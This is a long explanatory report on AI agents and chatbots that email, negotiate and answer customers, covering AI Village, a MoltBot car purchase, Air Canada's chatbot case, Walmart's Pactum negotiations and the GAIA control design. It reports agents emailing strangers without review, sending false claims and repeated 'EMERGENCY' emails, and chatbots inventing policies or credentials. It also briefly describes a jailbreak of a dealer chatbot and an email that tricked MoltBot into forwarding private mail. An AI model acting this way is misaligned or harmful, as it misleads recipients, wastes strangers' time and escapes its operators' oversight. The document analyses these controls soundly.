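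Willison objected that the organizers had let agents email real people without any human review. He argued that a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time, so fewer errors would not have solved the problem. Binksmith replied that the time wasted was probably small, though he conceded that the project should have acted when the agents first started emailing organizations. He is probably right about a single thank-you note, which takes a minute to read. The larger concern is that an agent can easily send many more. If 300 emails arrive and each takes two minutes to read and dismiss, the recipients lose ten hours in total, and the sender has no reason to notice. Willison (2026) made the same argument more strongly about another experiment, in which an agent sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change orders it had got wrong.

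The project's staff first responded on December 26 by changing the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited emails and sending the agents a message to the same effect. Willison at first thought it would be better to cut off their Google accounts, but then noticed that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere. Forbidding an act does not remove the means to do it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had posted publicly against instructions.

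By June 2026 the project had added an approval step. Before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve only messages that would provide substantial value to the recipient. For first contacts, this returns the agents close to the advisory stage. They can still reply to people who wrote to them first, and contact AI systems outside the project, without approval. The approval step also relies partly on obedience, because an agent that is denied receives a prompt not to send the message but could still send it from its mailbox.

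### The car buyer who kept the signature

In early 2026 the programmer AJ Stuyvenberg had a personal agent bargain for a car. The agent was MoltBot (earlier Clawdbot, later OpenClaw), an open-source program that people run on their own computers. Mason's *You Could Use AI to Negotiate Your Next Car Purchase* retells Stuyvenberg's account. He told the agent to research fair prices on Reddit, collect quotes from eight to ten nearby dealerships, and use them against one another to bargain for the lowest price it could get.

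The agent had a browser and email. It filled in contact forms on the dealers' websites, and when a dealer emailed a quote, it replied with competing quotes from other dealers. If a dealer phoned or texted, Stuyvenberg and the agent moved the conversation back to email. After three days they had a deal, and he went to the showroom only to sign the paperwork. Mason puts the saving at more than $4,200.

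Stuyvenberg approved the plan in advance and the purchase at the end. Between those approvals, the agent could choose dealers and press for lower prices without him reviewing every message. The agent therefore stayed operational. His signature protected him from buying the wrong car, but a dealer could not make its quote private again once the agent had shown it to a rival.

The $4,200 is weak evidence of the agent's skill, since nobody knows what Stuyvenberg would have paid after three days of emailing dealers himself. A determined buyer has always been able to ask ten dealers for quotes and buy from one. The agent reduced the buyer's effort, but each dealer still had to prepare a quote.

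Mason counts it as an advantage that the dealers took the agent for an ordinary customer. They apparently did not know they were dealing with a machine, unlike suppliers that bargain with Walmart's negotiation software. Mason's safety advice is mostly about protecting the owner and does nothing for the dealers. Mason recommends using a separate email address and phone number, running the agent on a separate computer and giving it only the access it needs. These precautions are sensible because researchers had shown that an email could trick MoltBot into forwarding its owner's private mail, and an agent that bargains has to read email from strangers.

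Companies already sell the same service. Fortune (2025) reported that CarEdge, an American car-buying company, had more than 2,000 paying customers within two months of launching an AI negotiator that contacts dealers from its own email address and phone number. Mason gives the price as $40 to $50. That fee discourages people from using an agent out of curiosity, whereas someone running an open-source agent pays little more to contact another dealer.

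### Consent and disclosure in law

Different rules apply to first contact by phone and by email. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling took effect at once and covered companies that were already making such calls.

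A caller now usually needs a person's consent before using an AI voice to call their mobile or residential line. The FCC's rules require written consent for marketing calls. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, and a court can triple that if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. The consent rule does not cover ordinary business landlines, including those of shops, but many small businesses give out a mobile number. The ruling does not settle whether listing that number in an online directory counts as consent.

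Callers who use an artificial voice must identify the person or business responsible at the start of the message. The 2024 ruling does not require them to disclose that the voice is artificial, though the FCC proposed that requirement separately in August 2024. The ruling has carried less weight in private lawsuits since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts are not bound by the FCC's interpretation of the Act.

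American federal law has no equivalent consent rule for email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a company send commercial email to people who never asked for it, provided that the headers and subject line are accurate, the message is identified as advertising and includes a postal address, and recipients can opt out. The sender must honor an opt-out within ten business days. The Act applies in full only to messages whose main purpose is to promote a commercial product or service, such as those from a supplier's AI sales agent that pitches toner to a thousand offices. The opt-out rule would not have helped Pike or the dealers, because the thank-you email to Pike sold nothing and a buyer's request for a quote isn't advertising. The European Union generally requires a company to get consent before it sends marketing email to individuals, with an exception for existing customers.

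Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design them so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies whatever the channel, and the disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A violation can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

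The AI Village notice and the introduction described by the Tom's Guide reporter are the kind of disclosure Article 50 calls for. Article 50 is harder to apply to a personal agent such as MoltBot. The Act's open-source exemption does not extend to systems covered by Article 50, but the duty falls on the provider who develops the system, not on an owner who tells it to write in his name. It is also debatable whether a general-purpose agent is "intended to interact directly" with a dealer merely because its owner gave it a mailbox.

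None of these rules would have stopped the email to Pike. Article 50 requires disclosure, which he got, and the American consent rule covers phone calls. Whoever runs an agent therefore largely decides whether it may write to strangers about something other than marketing.

### Controls on outgoing messages

A firm that doesn't review every outgoing message has to set limits before the system starts and look for problems while it runs. An "undo send" button only delays an email for a few seconds, so it doesn't remove the need for either step.

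The most direct limit is a list of approved recipients. The toner system could write freely to the firm's five regular suppliers but would need the manager's approval to write to anyone else. A mail server can enforce the list by refusing to deliver to other addresses, whatever the model was told. The firm would also have to stop the system from using web forms and outside mail accounts, since MoltBot first reached the dealers through their websites. With this limit, the system can no longer find a cheaper supplier and write to it on its own. The AI Village arrangement addresses this by having a person approve new recipients but not every reply, which leaves that person far fewer messages to read.

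Volume caps limit the damage from unforeseen mistakes. A cap should count messages to each recipient as well as the total, because ten emails to one supplier are worse than one email to each of ten suppliers. The system should also stop sending when something looks wrong. The AI Village agents invented most of the addresses they wrote to, so a rule that halted sending after five undeliverable emails would probably have ended the campaign early.

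But a cap on each agent can't protect a recipient from many agents. If fifty people each have an agent contact the same ten dealers once, every dealer gets fifty enquiries even though no agent has exceeded a cap of ten. Google can limit its calls to a shop across all its users because the calls all go through Google. People who run their own agents have no common operator to keep count, so dealers would have to filter the enquiries themselves or insist on a phone call.

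Disclosing that an AI system sent a message helps recipients decide how much effort an answer deserves. The disclosure should come at the top, before the recipient has spent time on the message, name the person or company responsible, and give a way to stop further messages. A model's name is not enough, since it led some people to blame Anthropic for the email to Pike. A dealer would want to know that an agent is collecting quotes, but operators have a reason to resist disclosure because the dealer may then make less effort.

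Somebody should read a random sample of the emails the system has sent. If half contain a false claim, as more than half did in the AI Village campaign, a reviewer who reads five has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one email in a hundred is wrong, a sample of twenty will miss the problem about four times out of five. A small sample is therefore likely to reveal frequent errors but miss an occasional false promise. The reviewer needs to compare each claim with the firm's records, since an email about a satisfied charity looks plausible to someone who doesn't know that the charity declined. Correcting a false claim then requires sending the recipient a second unsolicited email.

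## Air Canada's chatbot and promises nobody meant to authorize

A chatbot that only answers questions on a company's website counts as an advisory system, since it does not write to strangers. But in the toner example, the person who reads the advice works for the firm and can catch a mistake before the firm acts on it. On an airline's website the reader is the counterparty, and usually nobody at the airline sees an answer before the customer relies on it.

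### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada offers reduced fares to passengers who travel because a close relative has died. The chatbot said that passengers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in this answer linked to a page on the airline's policy, and that policy excluded requests made after the trip. The Canadian law firm Lerners notes that Moffatt did not open the page.

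Moffatt also spoke by phone that day to an Air Canada representative, who said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the representative mentioned whether passengers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the refund on November 17. In February 2023 the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but still paid no refund.

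Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this, in his own words, as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

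The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one part against the other. Finally, Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but never submitted the relevant text.

Moffatt won the claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. On negligence, Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish whether software composed the false answer or an employee wrote it. The chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a prewritten answer is quite possible.

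The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. Two errors in its calculation each reduced the damages by $10. By the tribunal's own figures for fares and taxes, the damages should have been $670.88.

### Compensation or a promise kept

The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on the chatbot's false statement. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and enforcing a promise can produce a very different sum from compensating someone for relying on a false statement.

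Suppose a toner supplier's chatbot tells an office manager that she can claim back $20 on every $70 cartridge, when no such rebate exists. She buys thirty, although she would otherwise have bought them from a rival at $64. Compensation for the false statement puts her where she would have been without it, so the supplier owes her $6 per cartridge, or $180. If the rebate were a binding promise, the supplier would owe her $20 per cartridge, or $600. If she would have paid this supplier $70 anyway, the false statement has lost her nothing, but a binding promise would still entitle her to $600.

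A company can also defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care, but taking care does not normally excuse it from paying a sum it has promised.

The two approaches happen to give the same result in Moffatt's case. The tribunal awarded the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares, which is also what the airline would have paid if it had honored the chatbot's answer. Anyone who looks only at the amount could easily mistake this for a contract case.

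*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, argues that courts should go further and apply apparent authority to chatbots, so that a business has to honor what its chatbot says. It cites an unverified Reddit post from February 2026 about a British business whose chat assistant invented an 80 percent discount, after which a customer placed an order for more than £8,000. Under apparent authority, the business might have to supply the goods at the discounted price, whereas under misrepresentation alone, a customer who got a full refund and had spent nothing else would have little to claim.

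Moffatt is weak authority even on misrepresentation, which is a separate question from whether software can form a contract. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the case as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

### A one-dollar car and an invented login rule

In December 2023 Chris Bakke tried the chatbot on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, he told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by saying that the reply was a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, which lists for $60,000 or more, and the chatbot agreed.

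The dealer did not sell him the car. Fullpath, which supplies chatbots to hundreds of dealers, shut down the one on the Watsonville site. Its chief executive claimed, according to Futurism, that most people who tried to make the bot misbehave had failed. A Business Insider article, also in the AI Incident Database, says the deal was not legally binding, which is very probably right, although no court ruled on it.

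Bakke could not have claimed misrepresentation either. He had dictated the chatbot's reply, so he had no reason to believe the dealer meant it, and he lost nothing. If the chatbot had offered a buyer 5 percent off without prompting, that buyer would be in a much stronger position, because dealers do give such discounts.

The support bot at Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, gave a customer false information without being tricked into it. In April 2025, Cursor's customers were being logged out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as a "core security feature", eWeek reports. Fortune found that "Sam" was an AI system and that the policy did not exist.

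Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologized on Reddit and told customers they could use as many machines as they liked. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company refunded the user who raised the problem, began labelling AI replies to support emails, and fixed the fault that caused the logouts. The refund appears to have been voluntary, with no court or regulator involved.

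The bot had invented a restriction, so customers had no promise to enforce, and most of the harm fell on the company. But a customer who bought a second subscription because of that email would have had a loss much like Moffatt's. The name "Sam" would have strengthened that customer's claim, since people have less reason to doubt an answer that seems to come from an employee.

### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

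The most authoritative ruling so far on a company's own chatbot comes from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, which decided against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, on May 12, 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment.

A user had asked Aesthetify's chatbot whether its managing directors, two doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes, and in two further answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist training. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

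Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided what it answered. The court replied that the company had decided to use the chatbot and could control it, since the company easily corrected the fault after the complaint. The judges relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated contract documents generated by software as the act of the company behind the software. They left open whether a company would also be responsible if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question, as Bakke did.

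The court prohibited Aesthetify from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered it to pay the association €260 in costs. No patient had to show a loss, because German unfair competition law prohibits misleading statements that are likely to affect a consumer's decision. A company can therefore break that law before anyone has relied on its chatbot.

The ruling is not final, and the court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026). In LG München I (2026), a Munich court likewise treated Google's AI search overviews as Google's own statements, but that case was about harm to the companies the overviews described.

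DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable American decision, although a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The firm suggests that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for their chatbots. That overstates Moffatt, where the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and the airline had offered no evidence that it had. An airline that could document its testing might have a stronger defence.

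Under the guidance of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about a general-purpose assistant. A user named Liang asked the assistant about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When he showed it evidence that the campus did not exist, Sixth Tone reports, the assistant promised him compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that the promise of 100,000 yuan did not express the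 provider's intention and that Liang could not reasonably rely on it. The court also found that the provider was not at fault, because it had displayed warnings and taken the usual measures to improve accuracy.

The Hangzhou court based its finding on the circumstances of the case, which would be different for a shop's own chatbot. An airline knows its own refund rules, but no provider can check what a general assistant says about every university.

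### What a permission setting leaves out

Air Canada was liable for its chatbot's answer whether or not the chatbot had permission to send emails or make payments. The airline became liable because Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, and permission settings don't record reliance. Air Canada would have had the answer in its chat log and the ticket in its booking system, but neither record shows that Moffatt bought the ticket because of the answer. The airline acknowledged the error almost three months after the chat, when Moffatt sent it a screenshot.

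A company can look for such cases by comparing the two records. It could find chats about prices or refunds where the customer bought something within a day, and check the chatbot's answers against its policy. A chatbot can quickly repeat the same mistake to many customers. If it gives 1,000 customers the same wrong answer and one in ten loses as much as Moffatt did, the damages come to about $65,000.

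### Disclaimers, approved answers and human staff

A disclaimer is meant to make reliance less reasonable. One helped the provider in Hangzhou, but a company shouldn't expect a disclaimer to protect it when its chatbot describes the company's own services. Aesthetify argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. The Hamm court found no evidence for this and thought that many people trust an answer more when it comes from a computer. It added that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that it expected customers to distrust.

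A specific warning next to the advice is more useful. In Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services rejected a claim for €8,159.66 against the bank Bunq. Bunq's chatbot had suggested that a customer move her money to a savings account, and a limit on withdrawals then kept her from using all of it for more than two months. But according to the chat log, the chatbot had told her right after the suggestion that she had two withdrawals left that month.

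Companies can also restrict a chatbot to approved material, but that doesn't guarantee correct answers. Aesthetify said its chatbot had drawn only on the company's own texts, none of which called the two directors specialists. The website advertised other doctors' specialist titles, and the chatbot may have attached those titles to the directors.

Aesthetify instructed its chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that removed the word from answers. This stops the known mistake, but the chatbot could still call the directors "fully qualified surgeons", and it can no longer tell a patient which doctors are specialists. A stricter design would let the chatbot choose only from complete answers written by staff. It would handle unusual questions badly, and staff can write a wrong answer, as may have happened at Air Canada.

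The remaining option is to pass some questions to a person. Dutch regulators want companies to offer every customer this option, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025). CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) reports that Chinese consumers often complain that they can't reach a person. A company should choose which questions to pass on by subject, because a chatbot that invents a policy may give no sign that the answer is unreliable. If 50 of 1,000 daily chats are about refunds and each takes an employee six minutes, handling them would take five hours of staff time a day.

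Even then, the employee has to know what the chatbot has already said. A human representative quoted Moffatt the fare on the day of the first booking, but nothing in the decision suggests that the representative knew the chatbot had advised claiming the reduced fare after the trip.

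## Walmart's automated negotiations with suppliers

Walmart uses software to bargain with suppliers over prices, payment dates and other contract terms. The company wants the software to reach agreements, whereas Air Canada did not intend its chatbot to promise anyone a refund. The software comes from Pactum, whose co-founder Martin Rand got the idea from a negotiation course at Harvard, according to Fortune (2021).

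### The Canadian pilot

Large companies usually negotiate only with their major suppliers. These typically account for 20 percent of a company's suppliers but 80 percent of its purchasing budget, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. The rest, known as tail-end suppliers, get a standard contract without negotiation. Walmart's Canadian division tested whether a chatbot could negotiate with them.

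*Harvard Business Review* described the test in "How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations" (November 2022). The pilot lasted three months and involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and staff from finance, treasury and legal, according to a summary of the article in Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023). The pilot covered goods and services that Walmart uses but does not resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services.

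The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers, against a target of 20 percent, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated, and its average payment term rose to 35 days. Talking Logistics bases the 64 percent on 100 invited suppliers rather than the 89 in the pilot, so there were between 57 and 64 agreements. Walmart later extended the system to transport rates, some goods for resale and mid-sized suppliers, and the share of suppliers approached that reached agreement rose to 68 percent.

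People tied to the project supplied these figures. Michael DeWitt, one of the article's authors, was Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing. Later savings figures vary widely. Two of DeWitt's co-authors put Walmart's average at 7 to 10 percent in the MIT Sloan Management Review article, while Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's claim of 3 percent. The figures may cover different countries and kinds of goods. They also depend on the price used for comparison. If nobody had negotiated a contract before, any discount from the old price counts as a saving.

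The evidence on suppliers' opinions comes from the same group of sources. In follow-up surveys, 67 percent of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83 percent liked being able to make a counteroffer. The share reported to prefer the chatbot to a human is about 75 percent in the Fox Business report, 82 percent in Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* and 85 percent in Pactum's *Can AI negotiate*. Even the lowest figure is high, but most of these suppliers had never had a human negotiator to compare the chatbot with, and some may have hesitated to criticize a large customer. Thunderbird School of Global Management's teaching case *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations* is less favorable. It reports difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships and in balancing automation with personal contact.

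### The steps of a delegated negotiation

Walmart's buyers and the managers who need the goods choose the suppliers and decide which trades are acceptable before the chatbot contacts anyone. Walmart might pay earlier in return for a lower price, replace its right to end the contract at will with a requirement for 60 days' written notice, or offer the supplier a chance to sell more products. Once they have programmed these trades, the buyer leaves the process, and the chatbot presents the options to a person at the supplier.

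A negotiation then has five steps, though the parties may repeat the middle ones several times.

| Step | What the software does | Can the deal stay unbinding? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Contacts the supplier and names the terms it wants to change | Yes |
| Offer | Proposes specific terms | Yes, if the offer is subject to approval |
| Counteroffer | Answers the supplier's figure with another | Yes, on the same condition |
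| Trade across terms | Gives way on one term to gain on another | Yes, if the whole package is subject to approval |
| Close | Accepts the terms or issues the contract | Only if a person must approve that deal before it takes effect |

A firm can therefore delegate every step before closing the deal and keep the system operational rather than transactional, as long as suppliers know its offers are subject to approval, as in the toner example.

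Pactum's sales page illustrates two short negotiations. In one, the software proposes a 2 percent year-end discount, the supplier offers 1.5 percent, and the software accepts because that is within the range the buyer set. In the other, a supplier paid 30 days after invoicing receives three proposals for later payment and accepts 75 days in return for an invitation to bid on every future request. Trading one term for another, as in the second negotiation, is harder to automate than negotiating a single term because somebody has to decide beforehand how much each term is worth.

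### How to set a limit on concessions

Suppose a firm buys $1,000,000 of packaging a year from one supplier and pays 30 days after each invoice. It would like to pay 30 days later. If the firm borrows at 8 percent interest, the delay is worth:

$1,000,000 × 0.08 × 30 ÷ 365 = about $6,575 a year

That is a little under 0.66 percent of the yearly purchases, so the firm lets the software accept a price increase of up to 0.65 percent in return for the full 30 days. The firm lets it settle without a person only if the increase is within that limit, the increase costs no more than the delay is worth, and the supplier adds no other obligation.

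| Supplier's proposal | Value of the delay | Cost of the price increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days later, same price | $6,575 | $0 | Settles |
| 30 days later, price up 0.4% | $6,575 | $4,000 | Settles |
| 30 days later, price up 0.9% | $6,575 | $9,000 | Escalates |
| 15 days later, price up 0.5% | $3,288 | $5,000 | Escalates |
| 60 days later, price up 1% | $13,151 | $10,000 | Escalates |
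| 30 days later, price up 0.3%, no other packaging supplier for two years | $6,575 | $3,000 | Escalates |

The software can make a counteroffer before it escalates, for example by answering the request for 0.9 percent with 0.5 percent.

The proposal for 15 days shows why a cap on price alone is not enough. Its 0.5 percent increase is under the cap but would lose the firm $1,712 a year. The proposal for 60 days would gain the firm $3,151 but still goes to a person because it exceeds the cap. The firm may accept that inconvenience because a supplier that waits an extra two months for its money could run into financial trouble.

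A deal at the limit is also barely worth making. At 0.65 percent, the firm pays $6,500 for a delay worth $6,575 and gains $75. The software should stop conceding at the limit, and a firm whose deals all end there gains almost nothing from the negotiations.

If the supplier borrows at 12 percent, waiting another 30 days for payment costs it $9,863 a year, and no increase within the limit would compensate it. The two companies should agree on earlier payment instead. Paying 30 days earlier would cost the buyer $6,575 and save the supplier $9,863, so a discount of about 0.8 percent would leave both better off. Software restricted to requesting later payment could not propose this deal. Walmart's chatbot could offer early payment as one of its concessions.

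### Whether a person still approves the deal

*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart used AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, a human expert approved the final agreement. By this account, Walmart's system was transactional for those items, while Maersk's was operational.

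The evidence about Walmart is limited, though. Revilla and Saenz describe the arrangement in one sentence and do not say who signs the contract. They call it "fully autonomous", but they also apply that label to a tool that the chip company AMD uses to mark up confidentiality agreements, and marking up a contract doesn't conclude it. Two months earlier, Walmart (2025) had written that it was still evaluating which actions suited autonomous agents and where human approval remained essential. That statement covered its AI agents in general, so it doesn't establish whether a person must approve supplier contracts.

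PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and that the terms are binding. This also doesn't establish whether a person approves the terms first, since they could be binding either way.

Pactum's agents follow the approval thresholds each customer sets and involve a person where company rules require it, according to Pactum's *Autonomous Procurement Platform*. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* advertises that Honeywell, an American industrial company, saved $65,000 in one negotiation without a buyer's involvement.

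Pactum also claims more than 50,000 such negotiations for more than 50 companies, and over $21 million in discounts. That averages about $420 per negotiation, although many were about payment dates rather than discounts. A day of a buyer's time would cost the company most of that sum or more, which helps explain why nobody had negotiated these contracts before. The cost of staff time also explains why companies are tempted to drop the approval step.

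Newer products automate more of the work. Pactum (2026) announced an agent that checks employees' purchase requests against contracts and price lists, looks for something worth negotiating, and then activates the negotiating agents. A routine purchase request may therefore start a negotiation. Vertice (2026) launched Ana, an agent that negotiates software purchases either from start to finish or with staff reviewing each round. Ana writes in the customer's style, learned from past emails, and Vertice sets no limit on contract value. Even a favorable article about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026) says that major contracts and strategic suppliers still require human judgment.

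### GAIA: a gate before bargaining

The makers of a tool like Walmart's chatbot could list its possible offers in advance. The MIT Sloan Management Review article calls such tools deterministic and claims that this rules out surprise results. A language model that writes its own messages, by contrast, can make an offer that nobody listed. Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, would call a system like Walmart's automated, because people define all its possible decisions beforehand. They reserve "autonomous" for agents that choose their own course, such as one that changes its negotiating strategy as it goes and has authority to finalize deals.

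Siming Zhao of Alibaba.com and Qi Li of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, propose controls for that situation in *GAIA* (2025). Their design requires three roles: a human principal, a counterparty, and a delegate, the language model that negotiates within limits. A second model may advise the delegate on tactics, but the principal's corrections override that advice.

GAIA separates screening, in which the delegate only gathers information, from negotiation. The principal lists the facts the delegate needs, and the system calculates the fraction it has learned. The delegate may not discuss offers until that fraction reaches a threshold, which Zhao and Li set at 0.7 by default. It must reach a second threshold, 0.85 by default, before it can finalize anything. In their hiring example, the list has 11 facts, so the delegate would need eight to discuss offers and ten to finalize.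 The purpose is to prevent the delegate from naming a price before it knows, say, the delivery date, and then having to take the price back.

The authorization boundary is the set of things the delegate may do without asking. In one purchasing example, the delegate may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 but must escalate if the supplier asks for $62,000. It may write that the company is exploring options, but not that the company commits to ordering 500 units by Friday. In Zhao and Li's main purchasing scenario, the delegate may not agree to any price or volume without approval, so it is operational rather than transactional.

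The system checks each message before sending it. If the draft contains binding language, the system rewrites it in tentative terms and requires approval. It also requires approval if the draft exceeds the boundary. When the system escalates, it pauses the negotiation and sends the principal a summary of the last messages, the missing facts, the limit at risk, and the options with their drawbacks. In the hiring example, a candidate asks for $105,000 when the approved maximum is $100,000, and the manager can hold at $100,000, seek a larger budget, or continue the search.

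Nobody has shown that GAIA works. Zhao and Li call it a "conceptual blueprint" and leave testing to future work. They suggest useful experiments, such as switching off the message check to count how many more unauthorized commitments get through. They acknowledge that software trained to detect commitments can miss a paraphrase. For example, "Consider it done" contains no obvious promise to buy, but a supplier could take it as one.

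Another weakness in the design is that GAIA keeps a running list of what the delegate has learned but not of what it has revealed. In one of the paper's own example replies, the delegate tells a counterparty who wants $65,000 that the approved range is $50,000 to $60,000. The message commits the principal to nothing and stays inside the boundary, so the check would probably let it through. A supplier that reads it has little reason to accept less than $60,000.

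### What approval at the end can still change

Suppose the packaging firm has a manager approve every deal before it takes effect. She sees a price increase of 0.4 percent, payment 30 days later and a net gain of $2,575. All three are within the limits, so she approves. The summary does not show whether the supplier would have accepted 0.1 percent or preferred to be paid early. The software chose which proposals to make, and she can only accept or reject the final deal.

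She can still refuse, but the supplier now knows that the firm was ready to pay 0.4 percent for 30 days, and will probably start from there next time. Other suppliers may learn the limit too, since software that uses the same rule with everyone will always stop at the same point. A supplier might also get the software to reveal its limit directly. PYMNTS describes a bargaining contest between AI agents in which one successful agent tricked its opponents into revealing their private positions.

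With so many deals, a manager's approval could easily become a formality. Pactum has claimed that its software negotiated with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at the same time. If 64 percent of them agreed, a manager would have 1,280 deals to approve. At ten minutes each, that would take 213 hours, or more than five working weeks.

Managers have always signed contracts that other people negotiated, but a manager can ask an employee to explain a price concession, and an employee handles far fewer negotiations at once than Pactum's software does. Pactum records every offer and counteroffer, so a manager could reconstruct the negotiation, although reading the record takes longer than reading the summary.

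Limits set beforehand affect every step of a negotiation, while a reviewer at the end can correct only one finished deal at a time. The firm can require the software to open with no price increase, concede 0.1 percent at a time, offer early payment as an alternative and never state its limit. Vendr's *The Authority on Software Pricing Transparency* describes a similar arrangement for software contracts, in which the customer approves the strategy and target before Vendr sends anything, and Vendr then negotiates. For business purchases in general, McKinsey sees the turning point in agents that act within spending thresholds and lists of preferred vendors, and escalate exceptions.

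This answer is convincing for prices and payment dates, which a firm can value in advance, but weaker for anything the firm did not foresee. For example, a supplier may mention in the chat that it is about to close a factory, and a rule about price and payment dates would not cover that.

A mistake in the limit also affects every deal. Suppose the packaging firm actually borrows at 5 percent, but somebody entered 8. Thirty days are then worth only $4,110, and each deal at the 0.65 percent limit loses $2,390 a year. With 100 suppliers of the same size, the firm would lose $239,000 a year, while the manager's summary would show a small gain on every deal. To find the mistake, she would have to check the interest rate, which is not part of any deal.

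A firm can reduce this risk by starting with a small group of suppliers and reading each negotiation in full. Most of Pactum's pilots involve around 150 suppliers. At ten minutes per negotiation, one person could read them all in 25 hours, and the firm could correct its limits before the software wrote to the other 1,850 suppliers.

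## Anthropic's experiments with AI agents that buy, sell and bargain

Walmart's buyers decide which trades the negotiating software may make before it contacts a supplier. Anthropic gave Claude much looser instructions in two experiments. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and in Project Deal, many copies of Claude traded employees' belongings with one another. Both experiments involved real money and goods, but the sums were small, the customers were mostly Anthropic staff, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

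### A shop in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic ran it with Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, was the shopkeeper and had instructions to make a profit and keep its balance above zero.

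Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack. It could also use an email tool to order from wholesalers and ask for physical help, but the tool sent no real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its staff stocked the shelves.

Claudius could not pay for anything itself in either phase, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before each purchase. It was therefore operational as a buyer but transactional as a seller, since it set prices, issued discount codes and gave goods away without anyone approving each sale.

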